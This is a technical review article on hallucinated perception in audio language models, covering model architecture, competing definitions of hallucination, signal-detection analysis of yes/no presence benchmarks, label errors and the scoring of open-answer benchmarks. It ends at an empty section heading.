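# Hallucinated perception in audio language models

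## What it means for a model to hallucinate a sound

An audio language model is a language model joined to an audio encoder, a network that turns sound into numbers the language model can use. It takes a recording and a written question and answers in text. People use these models to transcribe speech, describe street noise, name the instruments in a song or answer free-form questions about any of these. In *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models*, a survey of tests for these models, Yang, Ho and Lee (2025) see working directly from the audio as the models' distinctive strength. Such a model can in principle pick up a speaker's identity, mood and surroundings without first passing the recording through a chain of separate recognisers.

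An audio hallucination is a claim about a recording, stated as fact, that the recording does not support. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026), a test set of 12,000 open questions about 3,000 clips, gives a simple example in which the clip contains only a doorbell and the question is how many times the cat meows. A model that answers "twice" has hallucinated. The answer is plausible and has the right form, and nothing in its wording distinguishes it from a real count. A recurring difficulty in research on the subject is therefore telling whether an answer came from the signal or from the language prior, which is what the model would expect given only its training and the words of the question.

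### From waveform to answer

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, called the waveform, that tracks air pressure over time. *Audio Flamingo Next* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes how an open model from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland processes a clip. The system first resamples the clip to a single channel with 16,000 numbers per second. It then computes a spectrogram, a table of how much energy falls in each of 128 frequency bands, using 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. A ten-second clip of a doorbell, which is 160,000 numbers after resampling, becomes roughly 1,000 columns of 128 numbers each.

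The encoder, derived from the speech recogniser Whisper, converts these columns into 50 vectors per second, each containing 1,280 numbers. A pooling step halves the rate to one vector every 40 milliseconds, or about 250 for the whole clip. The adapter, a small two-layer network, then maps each vector into the space where the language model represents words. The language model, here the seven-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-7B, was originally text-only. It receives the converted vectors (the "audio tokens") in the same prompt as the written question, much as if they were additional words.

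From there the model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *From Attention to Semantics*, write the general rule as a conditional probability, which in words is:

p(next token | system text, audio tokens, question, answer so far)

The probabilities of the next token can depend on four inputs, including the audio, but they do not have to vary with the audio. A model whose output does not change with the audio still produces complete, grammatical answers.

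The adapter starts from random values, so developers have to train it. In *FireRedAudio* (2026), the developers froze both the encoder and the language model at this stage and trained only the adapter, on 180 billion tokens of speech recognition data. They chose transcription because it offers dense and well-defined pairs of sound and text. The choice is sensible, but it means the adapter first learns to connect spoken words to language, and learns other sounds, such as doorbells, only later, if at all.

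Some models have no encoder. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) describes a system that passes the spectrogram through a lightweight projection directly into the language model, and mentions that Google did the same with Gemma 4 12B in June 2026. These models still generate answers in the same way as models with an encoder, so the prior can influence their answers in the same way.

### Where the prior can supply the answer

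The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls the arrangement of encoder, adapter and language model "intentionally asymmetric". In this design, the encoder supplies a stable summary of the acoustics, and the language model handles meaning, context and instructions. So the language model, which learned mostly from text, determines what a sound means.

An engineering failure shows what such a component does when no usable sound reaches it. The developers behind *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) first tried to leave out the acoustic encoder and to feed short frames of raw audio to a text model whose weights they had frozen. The word error rate stuck near 94 per cent. What the model wrote was not gibberish, however, but "fluent text unrelated to the audio". (The encoder-free system described above avoids this fate, presumably because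 its language model can adjust its own weights to the spectrogram.)

Often the wording of a question reveals the answer. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, cite a test item that asks the model to identify the source of "the moo sound". Any text model can answer "a cow". Foo and colleagues distinguish a test's *text prior*, the extent to which it can be solved from wording and general knowledge alone, from *audio reliance*, the extent to which performance depends on the signal.

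Why does training not stamp this habit out? The clearest argument comes from work on images. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare two idealised models. One uses the image as well as possible. The other ignores the image and does the best it can from the question. They prove that the gap between the two in average training loss is exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

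where A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known, and H(A | Q, V) is what remains once the image is known too. If most training questions resemble the one about the moo, the two uncertainties are nearly equal, the gap is close to zero, and the training loss hardly distinguishes a model that looks from one that does not. The proof uses no property peculiar to pictures, so it carries over with a recording in place of the image. How close real audio training sets come to this condition is an empirical matter which the proof cannot settle.

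Ahmed and colleagues also argue that ordinary training data never pair a question with missing or mismatched evidence, so the loss doesn't constrain what a model does in that situation. They assume that the model then averages over the inputs that the question makes likely, and in effect answers about the most likely one. For example, people who ask how often a cat meows usually have a recording of a cat, so a model given no audio might answer "twice", which would be reasonable for the recording it would usually receive. They did not observe this averaging inside a model, but it would explain why invented details tend to be so ordinary.

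A model can answer from its prior even when information about the sound has reached its last layer. In *Where Does the Sound Go?*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026) built small audio language models around a four-billion-parameter language model and traced acoustic information through the encoder, adapter, language model and output layer. At each stage they tested whether a simple classifier could recover the right answer from the model's internal numbers. On NSynth, a collection of musical notes, a classifier fitted to the output of one encoder reached 97 per cent accuracy, while the finished model picked the right option 14 per cent of the time. The information was still recoverable at the language model's last layer. When they retrained only the few rows of the output layer that produce the option letters, accuracy on six tasks rose by 30 to 42 points on average, depending on the encoder.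 The models had been trained on transcription, captioning and emotion recognition, so their poor multiple-choice answers about musical notes are perhaps unsurprising, and larger commercial systems may behave differently.

### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers agree on the cat and the doorbell. They disagree about a good deal else, and the disagreement affects what their figures measure.

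Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HalluAudio*, a set of more than 5,000 human-checked questions on speech, environmental sound and music, define audio hallucination as a claim by the model that the acoustic evidence does not support. They list three representative cases:

- fabrication, where the model asserts a sound event that did not occur;
- contradiction of the evidence, where the answer conflicts with something definite in the recording, such as the order of two sounds;
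- unjustified affirmative bias, where the model answers "yes" on insufficient evidence or none.

The last item, affirmative bias, differs from the others because it is a tendency across many answers, which no single "yes" can show. If the model says "yes" to a sound that is absent, that answer is already a fabrication. Affirmative bias may explain the fabrication. It is also a reason for caution about the model's correct answers, since a model that says "yes" to everything will be right whenever the sound is present.

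Soi and colleagues define hallucination as a lack of *groundedness*, meaning that a response presents information as fact without support from the relevant evidence. They distinguish *context hallucinations*, which are claims about the clip that the audio doesn't support, from *knowledge hallucinations*, which are claims about the wider world that external facts don't support. A model produces a knowledge hallucination if it names the person who recorded a clip of shattering glass, or reports the contents of the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas", a reference work that Soi and colleagues made up. A response is grounded if it answers from the evidence, corrects a false premise or admits that it cannot tell. *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses a similarly broad definition, in which hallucinated content lacks support from the input or from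 factual knowledge.

Suppose a model responds to the doorbell clip with, "That is a doorbell. Electric doorbells date from the nineteenth century." The second sentence is true, but no recording of a doorbell could support it. Taken literally, Zhao and colleagues' definition would make it a hallucination, which they can hardly intend. Under Soi and colleagues' definition, the sentence is checked against historical fact, so it doesn't count as one. Their division is better for this reason, and also because it separates errors of perception from errors of knowledge. A model could identify every sound correctly and still invent a date, so knowledge hallucinations are poor evidence about its use of audio.

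*MIRAGE* (2026), a study of image models, reserves "mirage" for confident descriptions of an input the user never provided, and "hallucination" for invented detail about an input that exists.

### How this differs from hallucination in text

If a text-only model invents a court case, a checker can search for it in the law reports, and if the model adds a detail to a summary, the checker can read the original document. The evidence is in words or can be put into words, so the checker compares one text with another. A reference work can't be used to check whether a cat meowed in a particular ten-second recording. Soi and colleagues object that text-based methods leave the audio itself unexamined.

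Hallucination is harder to identify in audio in one respect, because somebody has to establish what the recording contains, usually with a human label or caption. Soi and colleagues use an automatic judge that reads the clip's description but has no access to the audio, and they acknowledge that these descriptions may leave out audible details. A correct observation can therefore be counted as a hallucination because the caption omits the sound. For example, if a caption mentions a doorbell but not the faint cat behind it, a model that reports the cat would appear to be hallucinating.

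In another respect, hallucination is easier to study in audio than in text, because an experimenter can alter the clip that a claim is supposed to rest on. They can silence the clip, swap it for another, blank out two seconds, or remove one sound and leave the rest. An experimenter can also delete a sentence from a source document, but a text model's claims about the world at large rest on its training data, which nobody can edit for a single question.

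### Mishearing, failed reasoning and refusal

A model can give a wrong answer about a recording without inventing anything. For example, it may mistake a doorbell for a telephone because the two sound alike, as a person in the next room might. Soi and colleagues make this distinction in the instructions for their judge of knowledge questions, which describe mishearing as "a perception error, not invention". Yet the clip does not support the claim that a telephone is ringing, so the mistake also counts as context hallucination on a strict reading, and as contradicted evidence in *HalluAudio*. Neither definition cleanly separates mishearing from invention, because both concern how the claim relates to the evidence, whereas mishearing depends on how the model arrived at the claim.

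Mishearings and hallucinations also can't be cleanly separated by attributing the first to the sound and the second to the model's prior. Sun and colleagues examined a clip for which Audio Flamingo 3, an earlier model in the same series as Audio Flamingo Next, described flowing water, which was there, and a bleating goat, which was not. They located the ten positions in the audio to which the model gave most weight while it wrote about the goat, silenced the corresponding stretches of the recording and ran the model again. Both the goat and the water disappeared from the answer, leaving only a crowd of people talking. The invented goat thus depended on the audio in some way, but we can't tell from this one case whether the model mistook some noise for a goat or whether the noise prompted a guess about the sort of scene in which goats turn up.

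Failed reasoning is easier to separate, at least in principle. Yang, Ho and Lee report on SAKURA, a benchmark that required models to combine something audible, such as an attribute of a speaker, with a fact they had learned. The models often failed even when they could identify the attribute and had the fact available. If a model identifies the doorbell and can state that doorbells announce visitors, but then says that nobody is at the door, the fault is in its inference. Zhao and colleagues likewise exclude failures that stem from complex reasoning or ambiguous input. However, their questions ask models to count how often a word occurs and to judge which of two sounds is louder, and a wrong count alone does not obviously show whether the model invented an occurrence or lost track of the count.

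The last case is a refusal such as "I cannot tell", which asserts nothing about the recording and so cannot be a hallucination if hallucinations are defined as claims. Soi and colleagues accept it as grounded. Zhao and colleagues define hallucination as an unsupported claim, but also call unwarranted refusals "a distinct hallucination mode". This seems to me too broad a use of the word, since a model that refuses to answer a plain question about the doorbell is failing to be useful.

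The answer "There is no sound in this clip" is also a claim about the audio, though it may look like caution, and it is false for the doorbell clip.

### Correct answers and audio-dependent answers

It is easy to confuse whether an answer is correct with whether it is audio-dependent, meaning that it changes when the relevant sound changes or disappears. The table shows how these two properties combine, using invented answers about the clip that contains only a doorbell.

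| | Depends on the audio | Does not depend on the audio |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | "What sound is this?" "A doorbell." With the ring silenced, the model answers that there is no clear sound. | "What household device makes the ding-dong sound?" "A doorbell." The model gives the same answer with no recording. |
| **Incorrect** | "What sound is this?" "A telephone." With the ring silenced, the model answers that there is no clear sound. | "How many times does the cat meow?" "Twice." The model gives the same answer when silence replaces the clip. |

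The correct answer about the ding-dong is a guess from the wording, as with the moo. The answer "telephone" is wrong, but it came from the audio signal. Scoring on correctness alone rewards the guess and penalises the telephone answer, which is the wrong way round for testing whether the model uses its audio input.

Foo and colleagues sort test items in a related way, by whether the model answers correctly with the audio and without it. Items it gets right both times are "text-solvable", and items it gets right only with the audio are "audio-needed". Two more categories cover items it gets right only without the audio and items it gets wrong both times. The last category can include items where the audio changed the model's answer, for example from "dog" to "telephone", when both answers are wrong. Detecting whether a model's answers depend on the audio therefore requires comparing the answers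 themselves as well as their scores.

An answer is grounded if the recording supports its claim, and audio-dependent if the model would have answered differently had the sound been different. An answer can be grounded without being audio-dependent. For example, the recording supports the lucky guess about the doorbell, but the model would have made the same guess if the sound had been different.

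### The logic of altering the audio

Dependence on the audio concerns how the model would have answered if the audio had been different, so examining a single answer cannot establish it. The experimenter has to run the model again with altered audio and the same question, then compare p(y | audio, question), the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers y, with p(y | altered audio, question). The experimenter can remove the audio entirely (the no-audio condition) or replace it with silence of the same length (a silent control) or an unrelated recording (a mismatched control). Partial alterations include blanking out a stretch of time or a band of frequencies (masking) and removing one sound from a mixture (source removal).

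Ahmed and colleagues turn the comparison into a single number for images. Their measure is

G = E[ KL( p(· | Q, V) ‖ p(· | Q, V′) ) ]

where V′ is another image drawn independently from those that go with the same question, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. G is zero only if the answer probabilities do not change with the image. They call G the "grounding" of a model, although in the terms used above it measures dependence, since a model that confuses every doorbell with a telephone would score well on it.

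Probabilities matter because the model's confidence can change while its top answer stays the same. Suppose a model is asked whether the clip contains a doorbell and gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. If replacing the clip with silence lowers this to 0.90, the divergence is about 0.02, and the audio made almost no difference. If silence lowers it to 0.60, the audio clearly contributed, even though the top answer is still "yes". Many systems also draw their answers at random from these probabilities, so a single changed answer may be due to chance, and the experimenter needs repeated runs on the original audio for comparison.

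If the alteration leaves the answer unchanged, this shows only that the model ignored the altered part of the recording, which counts against the model only if that part carried the evidence. Suppose a doorbell rings once, in the third second of a ten-second clip. Silencing the last five seconds should not change the answer "a doorbell", even from a model that listens perfectly. If the bell rings twice, silencing one ring leaves the other. For some questions, the right answer stays the same under any alteration of this kind. A doorbell clip contains no cat, and neither does silence, so "no" is the correct answer to a question about a cat in both conditions. An unchanged answer becomes informative when the experimenter has removed all of the evidence and the correct answer has changed as a result.

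Altering the audio can change a model's answer even if the original answer was wrong. The telephone disappears from the answer when the ring is removed, and the goat disappeared when Sun and colleagues silenced parts of their clip, though neither was ever there. The alteration itself can also affect the answer. Foo and colleagues prefer to omit the audio entirely because earlier work had found that silence interferes with a model's output whatever the task. An abrupt cut or a drop in overall loudness might do the same. Researchers can check for this by making an equally large alteration where it shouldn't matter, such as blanking out a second of the clip in which nothing rings. If the answer changes there as well, the model is reacting to the alteration itself.

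A stricter test is to replace the doorbell with a barking dog. A model that uses the sound correctly should then answer "a dog", not just stop answering "a doorbell". But this tests only one clip and one pair of sounds, and a model that can tell dogs from doorbells may still confuse doorbells with telephones. The test has to cover the distinctions that matter for the question being studied.

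## Yes-or-no questions about sounds that are absent

Asking a model whether a sound is present is the most direct way to test whether it claims sounds that are not there. An experimenter takes a clip that comes with a list of its sounds and asks one presence question about a sound on the list ("Is there a sound of a doorbell?") and another about a sound that is not ("Is there a sound of a cat?"). A "yes" to the second question is a false alarm and, if the list is right, an audio hallucination. Over thousands of clips, the hit rate is the share of present sounds to which the model answers "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of absent sounds to which it answers "yes".

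The design comes from research on images. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced a test called POPE in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They took 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which annotators had marked 80 kinds of object, and asked six yes-or-no questions about each, three about objects in the picture and three about objects missing from it. Earlier researchers had counted the invented objects in captions, but that count depended heavily on how they asked for the caption. When Li and colleagues requested "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the share of invented objects in one model's captions rose from 10.5 to 18.8 per cent. Yes-or-no answers avoid this problem, and a program can mark them without interpreting prose.

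### Choosing the absent sounds

Any clip lacks thousands of sounds, so the experimenter has to choose which ones to ask about. For images, Li and colleagues tried choosing absent objects at random, choosing those most common in the whole collection ("popular" sampling), and choosing those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture ("adversarial" sampling). The questions about present objects stayed the same in all three cases.

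For InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, the hit rate stayed between 93 and 94 per cent. The false-alarm rate, calculated from the published figures, rose from 16 per cent with random objects to 31 per cent with popular ones and 45 per cent with adversarial ones, although the model and the photographs were the same. A false-alarm rate therefore means little without knowing how the experimenter chose the absent items.

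The language prior is the likely reason. A car horn is a good guess for a clip of traffic, and a harp is a bad one, so a model that guesses from context will reject the harp and accept the horn. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026) reports this pattern for Qwen2.5-Omni, which gave a confident false "yes" for 76.3 per cent of adversarial sounds and 23.7 per cent of random ones. (The two figures add up to exactly 100, so they may be shares of all the confident errors and not separate rates.)

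### Models that could caption a clip but not answer questions about it

Kuan, Huang and Lee (2024), in *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions*, applied the design to sound. They used AudioCaps, a set of short clips with human-written captions, to derive 15,110 questions about present sounds and, for each of the three sampling rules, the same number about absent sounds. They asked four audio language models the questions in five wordings. For comparison, they built two cascades, in which a dedicated captioning model describes the clip, a speech recogniser transcribes it, and a text-only model (ChatGPT or LLaMA) answers from the resulting text.

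When absent sounds were chosen at random, SALMONN-7B accepted about 87 per cent of them and Qwen-Audio-Chat about 70 per cent. The ChatGPT cascade accepted only 2 per cent, but it also missed nearly four in ten of the sounds that were present. Adversarial sampling raised the false-alarm rate to 88 per cent for Qwen-Audio-Chat and 20 per cent for the cascade. SALMONN-7B did slightly better on adversarial sounds than on random ones, so the ordering that Li and colleagues found in images does not always hold.

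The same models were comparable to the dedicated captioner at captioning. About 28 per cent of the objects in Qwen-Audio-Chat's captions were invented, compared with 33 per cent for SALMONN-7B and 27 per cent for the captioner. Kuan and colleagues concluded that the models could process the audio but failed to understand questions about whether a sound was present. They then added short instructions before the question. "Listen." raised SALMONN-7B's F1 score by 5 points, while an instruction to consider the question carefully raised it by 28. A third model, LTU-AS, got worse with every instruction they tried.

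The contrast is real, but it supports the conclusion less firmly than it seems to. The models captioned only about as well as the dedicated captioner, and roughly half of that captioner's captions contained at least one invented object. A caption also contains only sounds the model mentions unprompted, whereas a presence question suggests a sound that the model can simply agree is there. A model that agrees with nearly every suggestion could still write decent captions. The models may have misunderstood the questions or may simply have been biased towards answering "yes", and the gain in F1 from an added instruction doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

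Li and colleagues had looked for a mismatch between yes-or-no answers and captions in image models and found almost none. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions, and "yes" for all 664 objects that its captions did mention. But they ran this check only on two models with a fairly balanced mix of answers, and left out the three that answered "yes" to nearly everything.

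### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, separates how well an observer can tell whether a sound is present from how readily the observer says "yes". The theory assumes that each question produces internal evidence for the sound, and that the observer says "yes" when this evidence passes a threshold. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies the distinction to hallucination. A model may make false claims because its evidence is poor or because its threshold is too low.

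*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, with H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the evidence for present sounds and the evidence for absent ones, in units of their spread. When d′ is zero, the model cannot tell present sounds from absent ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a negative value means the model is biased towards answering "yes".

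A model that answers "yes" to 100 questions about present sounds and 100 about absent ones scores 100 hits and 100 false alarms, for an accuracy of 50 per cent. Its precision (the share of its "yes" answers that are right) is 0.5 and its recall (the share of present sounds it accepts) is 1. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, even though the model has not distinguished present sounds from absent ones. MultiModal-GPT, one of the image models that Li and colleagues tested, answered "yes" to every question about popular and adversarial objects, for an accuracy of 50.00 per cent and an F1 of 66.67. Li and colleagues also cite the stability of F1 across four wordings as a strength of the method, but they checked this with LLaVA, which said "yes" to over 95 per cent of questions. Its F1 scores of 66.67 to 68.65 are close to what a model would get by always answering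 "yes".

When a model's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 1, d′ needs a correction because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applies it to people judging photographs of hazards. With 100 trials of each kind, both rates become 0.995 and d′ is zero, as it should be.

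Models with equal accuracy can also behave very differently. In the experiment by Kuan and colleagues, SALMONN-13B and the LLaMA cascade had almost the same accuracy on random absent sounds. The table compares them with the model that always answers "yes". The hit rates, the F1 for "yes", d′ and c are calculated from the published figures.

| | Always "yes" | SALMONN-13B | LLaMA cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
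| Hit rate | 100% | 98.6% | 46.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 100% | 63.4% | 11.4% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 67.6% | 67.5% |
| F1, counting "yes" as the target | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| F1, counting "no" as the target | 0 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Criterion c | −2.6 | −1.3 | 0.6 |

SALMONN-13B answers "yes" for most sounds, whether or not they are present, while the cascade answers "no" for more than half of the sounds that are present. Which system has the higher F1 depends on which answer counts as the target. Kuan and colleagues chose "no", which is reasonable for a study of hallucination, and the cascade scores much higher on their measure. SALMONN-13B has the higher d′, which suggests that it separates present from absent sounds better. This comparison is uncertain because d′ changes quickly when a rate is close to 100 per cent, and because the formula assumes that the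 evidence is equally spread for present and absent sounds. Without adjustment, the cascade is still the better choice for someone who wants few false alarms, but moving a system's threshold for answering "yes" is much easier than improving its sensitivity.

### Pairs of clips and stepwise prompting

In a follow-up, *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?*, Kuan and Lee (2024) built clips whose contents they largely controlled. They took an AudioCaps recording as background and mixed in isolated sounds, such as a dog's bark or a cough, from two other collections. They paired each clip with a version that lacked one of the added sounds and asked the model the same question about both. The right answer was "yes" for one clip and "no" for the other, so a model that always gave the same answer would get only one of them right. They wrote 10,800 of these questions about whether a sound was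 present. Another 3,116 asked which of two sounds came first, and 1,614 asked who made a sound, for example whether the infant or the woman was crying. These also came in pairs, with the order or the sources reversed.

Qwen2-Audio-Instruct answered "yes" to 92 per cent of the presence questions. The questions came in pairs, one about a clip with the sound and one about a clip without it. The model got both right in 3.8 per cent of pairs, and in 95.4 per cent it was right only about the clip with the sound. The best system, a cascade, got both right in 16.3 per cent. Random guessing would get both right in 25 per cent, so every system did worse than chance on this measure, mostly because a system that strongly favours either answer tends to get one clip in each pair wrong.

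Order and source were no easier. Qwen2-Audio-Instruct answered "yes" to 99 per cent of the questions about order.

Kuan and Lee proposed a remedy called MATCH. The experimenter first asks the model to describe the audio, then asks the presence question in the same conversation, so that the model's own description is in context when it answers. F1 on the presence questions rose for every open model and tripled for some, which Kuan and Lee present as a marked improvement. The table shows accuracy and recall before and after MATCH for the four models that gave a usable answer to every original question.

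| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 96.9% → 81.6% | 83.7% → 46.8% | 0.9 → 1.0 | −1.4 → −0.4 |
| SALMONN-7B | 96.5% → 63.7% | 88.7% → 39.7% | 0.6 → 0.6 | −1.5 → 0.0 |
| SALMONN-13B | 95.5% → 47.0% | 76.5% → 16.8% | 1.0 → 0.9 | −1.2 → 0.5 |
| LTU-AS | 66.5% → 28.4% | 60.3% → 23.8% | 0.2 → 0.1 | −0.3 → 0.6 |

MATCH barely changed sensitivity for these four models. It made them more likely to answer "no", which reduced false alarms but also lost them many correct "yes" answers. This can still be useful, because a model whose threshold is far from the middle is less accurate than its sensitivity allows, and accuracy rose for three of the four. But the figures are little evidence that describing the clip first helped the models tell which sounds were in it.

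Gemini-1.5-flash shows how F1 can mislead in the other direction. Under MATCH its F1 went up from 58.9 to 66.7 while its accuracy fell from 54.1 to 45.3 per cent and its share of fully correct pairs from 10.2 to 2.2. With "no" as the target, 66.7 is the score for always saying "no". (Replies that contained neither "yes" nor "no" may account for part of the fall in accuracy.)

### Busy clips and the wording of the question

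Lee, Jung and Lee (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Multi-Event Audio Grounding in Audio LLMs*, using 71,174 clips from an expanded version of AudioCaps. A language model extracted sound events from the human captions as pairs of source and action, such as "dog, barking". Human annotators then merged duplicates, so that "male" became "man" and "gunshot" became "gun, shooting". This left 145,236 events of 578 types. About a quarter of the clips contained one event, half contained two, and the rest contained three to five.

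They excluded absent sounds that were too similar to those in the clip. If a clip contains a man talking, a "yes" to "person chattering" is hardly a hallucination, though a list that ignored similarity would count it as one. They represented each event type as a vector using ReCLAP, a model trained to match descriptions with sounds. For each event in the clip, they ranked all the types by similarity and discarded the nearest 30 per cent, about 173 types. They then drew five absent events at random from the rest. Using a model trained on sound matters because similar sounds can have dissimilar names. ReCLAP ranked a running saw 95th in similarity to "vibrating", close enough to exclude, while the text-only model T5 ranked it 538th.

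The procedure yielded about 356,000 questions about absent events and over 500,000 questions per model in total. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3-Omni-30B, two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, and Audio Flamingo 3 with 12 wordings, which combined four forms of the question with three instructions to answer only "yes" or "no".

The hit rate fell by about 29 percentage points between clips with one event and clips with five, and the false-alarm rate rose by about 8. Because the rates moved in opposite directions, the model was worse at telling present sounds from absent ones in the busier clips, whatever happened to its threshold. Lee and colleagues suggest that complexity strengthens a bias towards "yes", but a stronger bias alone would have raised the hit rate too. The rise in false alarms is all the more striking because a clip with five events excludes more of the candidate sounds, which should make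 the absent ones easier to reject. However, only 0.5 per cent of the clips (about 350) had five events, and a busy recording is also more likely to contain sounds that the caption leaves out.

Models were hardly less likely to report absent sounds in clips where they had recognised most of the present ones. Lee and colleagues selected the clips where a model had correctly accepted at least 75 per cent of the present events. The model's false-alarm rate on those clips was at most 0.3 points lower than its overall rate.

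Wordings that produced more hits also tended to produce more false alarms, the opposite of the pattern for complexity. Qwen3-Omni had its highest rates of both with "Can you hear a sound of" (91.8 per cent hits and 11.5 per cent false alarms) and its lowest with "Is there any occurrence of" (86.4 and 5.6 per cent). These rates give d′ values of 2.6 and 2.7, so the model's sensitivity was practically the same but its threshold for answering yes differed. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni, the wordings at the two extremes give d′ values of 2.5 and 2.6. Audio Flamingo 3 varied most with wording, and its false alarms ranged from 3.4 to 21.0 per cent.

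*Represented but misread* (2026) reports something similar for language models judging texts. Changes meant to shift the models' bias left their sensitivity roughly constant, and the criterion depended on both the model and its prompt. It is therefore risky to conclude from one test that a model is biased towards "yes". Qwen2-Audio, which tended to answer "yes" on the paired clips, correctly rejected 78 per cent of absent sounds on one of the two sets in *SpotSound* (2026) and 44 per cent on the other.

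### Faulty labels

All these rates are accurate only if the list of sounds in the clip is complete. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people re-examine the 500 POPE photographs. Of the randomly chosen objects labelled absent, 0.3 per cent were present and 1.3 per cent were ambiguous. Of the adversarially chosen ones, 2.2 per cent were present and 7.3 per cent were ambiguous. This difference is expected, because an object that usually accompanies the others in a picture is more likely to be present but missed by the annotator. Adversarial sampling, which best exposes a model's reliance on context, therefore also produces the most incorrect or ambiguous labels.

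Labels for present objects were worse, with 9.3 per cent wrong and 13.8 per cent ambiguous. With corrected labels, the model that had ranked first by average F1 dropped to tenth. A small rate of bad labels can also account for a large share of a good model's apparent errors. *SpecLook* (2026) describes an image system that gave 234 answers counted as wrong on POPE after a single look at the picture. With the corrected labels, 137 of them were right and another 41 were removed as ambiguous.

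Nobody appears to have published a comparable correction for the audio sets, and there is reason to expect more labelling errors in them. The MSCOCO annotators checked every picture for all 80 kinds of object, but an AudioCaps caption describes the most noticeable sounds. It can easily omit a faint one, like the cat behind the doorbell, so that a correct "yes" is counted as a false alarm. Mixing in sounds, as Kuan and Lee did, removes doubt about the added sound but not about what else the background contains. The similarity filter of Lee and colleagues also lowers the risk, but it excludes the confusable sounds on which models are most likely to err.

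### When "no" is a habit

A model may correctly answer "no" without using the recording. Gemini-1.5-pro said "yes" to only 4.0 per cent of Kuan and Lee's presence questions and correctly rejected 96.6 per cent of absent sounds. It got both clips right in only 2.2 per cent of pairs, although Kuan and Lee interpret the commercial models' high rejection rates as better performance on hallucination questions. Gemini models sometimes replied that they were text-based and could not listen.

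Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) describe a comparable bias in text models in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*. They found that the models tend to answer "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer, and that offering "I don't know" as an option generally reduces this. Presence questions that allow only "yes" or "no" lack that option.

Khalooei and Sabokrou (2026), in *Does Location Matter?*, reran Kuan and Lee's presence questions on Qwen2-Audio and two newer models, and found opposite biases. Qwen2-Audio said "yes" to 87.1 per cent of the questions they sampled, and Audio Flamingo 3 to 11.0 per cent of the full set. Audio Flamingo 3 was right 93 per cent of the time when it said "yes", but since about half the questions concern sounds that are present, it must have missed roughly four in five of those sounds. When they asked the questions without any audio, Qwen2-Audio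 still gave "yes" an average probability of about 0.93, and Audio Flamingo 3 gave it a probability near zero. Each model's usual answer was thus the one it would have given without a recording. On this test, a "yes" from Audio Flamingo 3 is informative because it departs from that default, but a "no" is very weak evidence that the sound is absent.

Yes-or-no questions also test only for sounds that the experimenter thinks to name. They would miss the fluent transcripts that Zhao and colleagues obtained from clips with no intelligible speech. They also don't test how a model responds to questions that presuppose a sound is there, such as "How many times does the cat meow?"

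## Benchmarks of open answers and the dispute over scoring

A program can score a question about whether a sound is present by looking for "yes" or "no" in the response. An open question, such as "What does the speaker say?", lets the model invent details, and a scorer must then judge whether a whole sentence or paragraph counts as a hallucination. Three benchmarks use different scoring methods, and the same responses can yield very different hallucination rates depending on the scorer.

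*AHa-Bench* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) classifies audio hallucinations by source as semantic, acoustic, or a confusion of the two. A model that heard someone say the word "doorbell" and reported a ringing doorbell would presumably belong in the last group. The seven open models tested had particular trouble with questions that required both the words and the sound. According to a comparison by Soi and colleagues, *AHa-Bench* has 906 questions on 396 clips, most of them yes-or-no questions and the rest transcription. For the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o reduces each reply to "Yes", "No" or "Unknown", and a program compares the result with the correct label, so nothing else in the reply affects the score.

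*HalluAudio*, by Zhao and colleagues, is larger, with 5,720 questions. They wrote a template for each task, such as "Does the word [A] appear before the word [B] in the recording?", and filled the gaps with the labels that came with each clip or with deliberately wrong ones. Three researchers then checked the questions and revised or discarded 4 to 5 per cent of them. Zhao and colleagues classify about a third of the questions as open-ended, but many of those ask which of two sounds is louder or faster, a choice between two options. Only about one question in seven asks for a number or a free description.

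Their scorer converts each reply to lower case, strips the punctuation and looks for keywords. "Yes, it does" becomes "Yes", "It appears three times" becomes "3", and "I cannot determine" becomes "Refusal". To check the templates, they reworded 1,000 questions by hand and found that the accuracy of five models changed by 0.7 points on average. This suggests that accuracy depends little on wording, but bias could still change. The experiments on presence questions showed that a new wording can raise hits and false alarms together, which leaves accuracy almost the same.

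### Transcripts of noise

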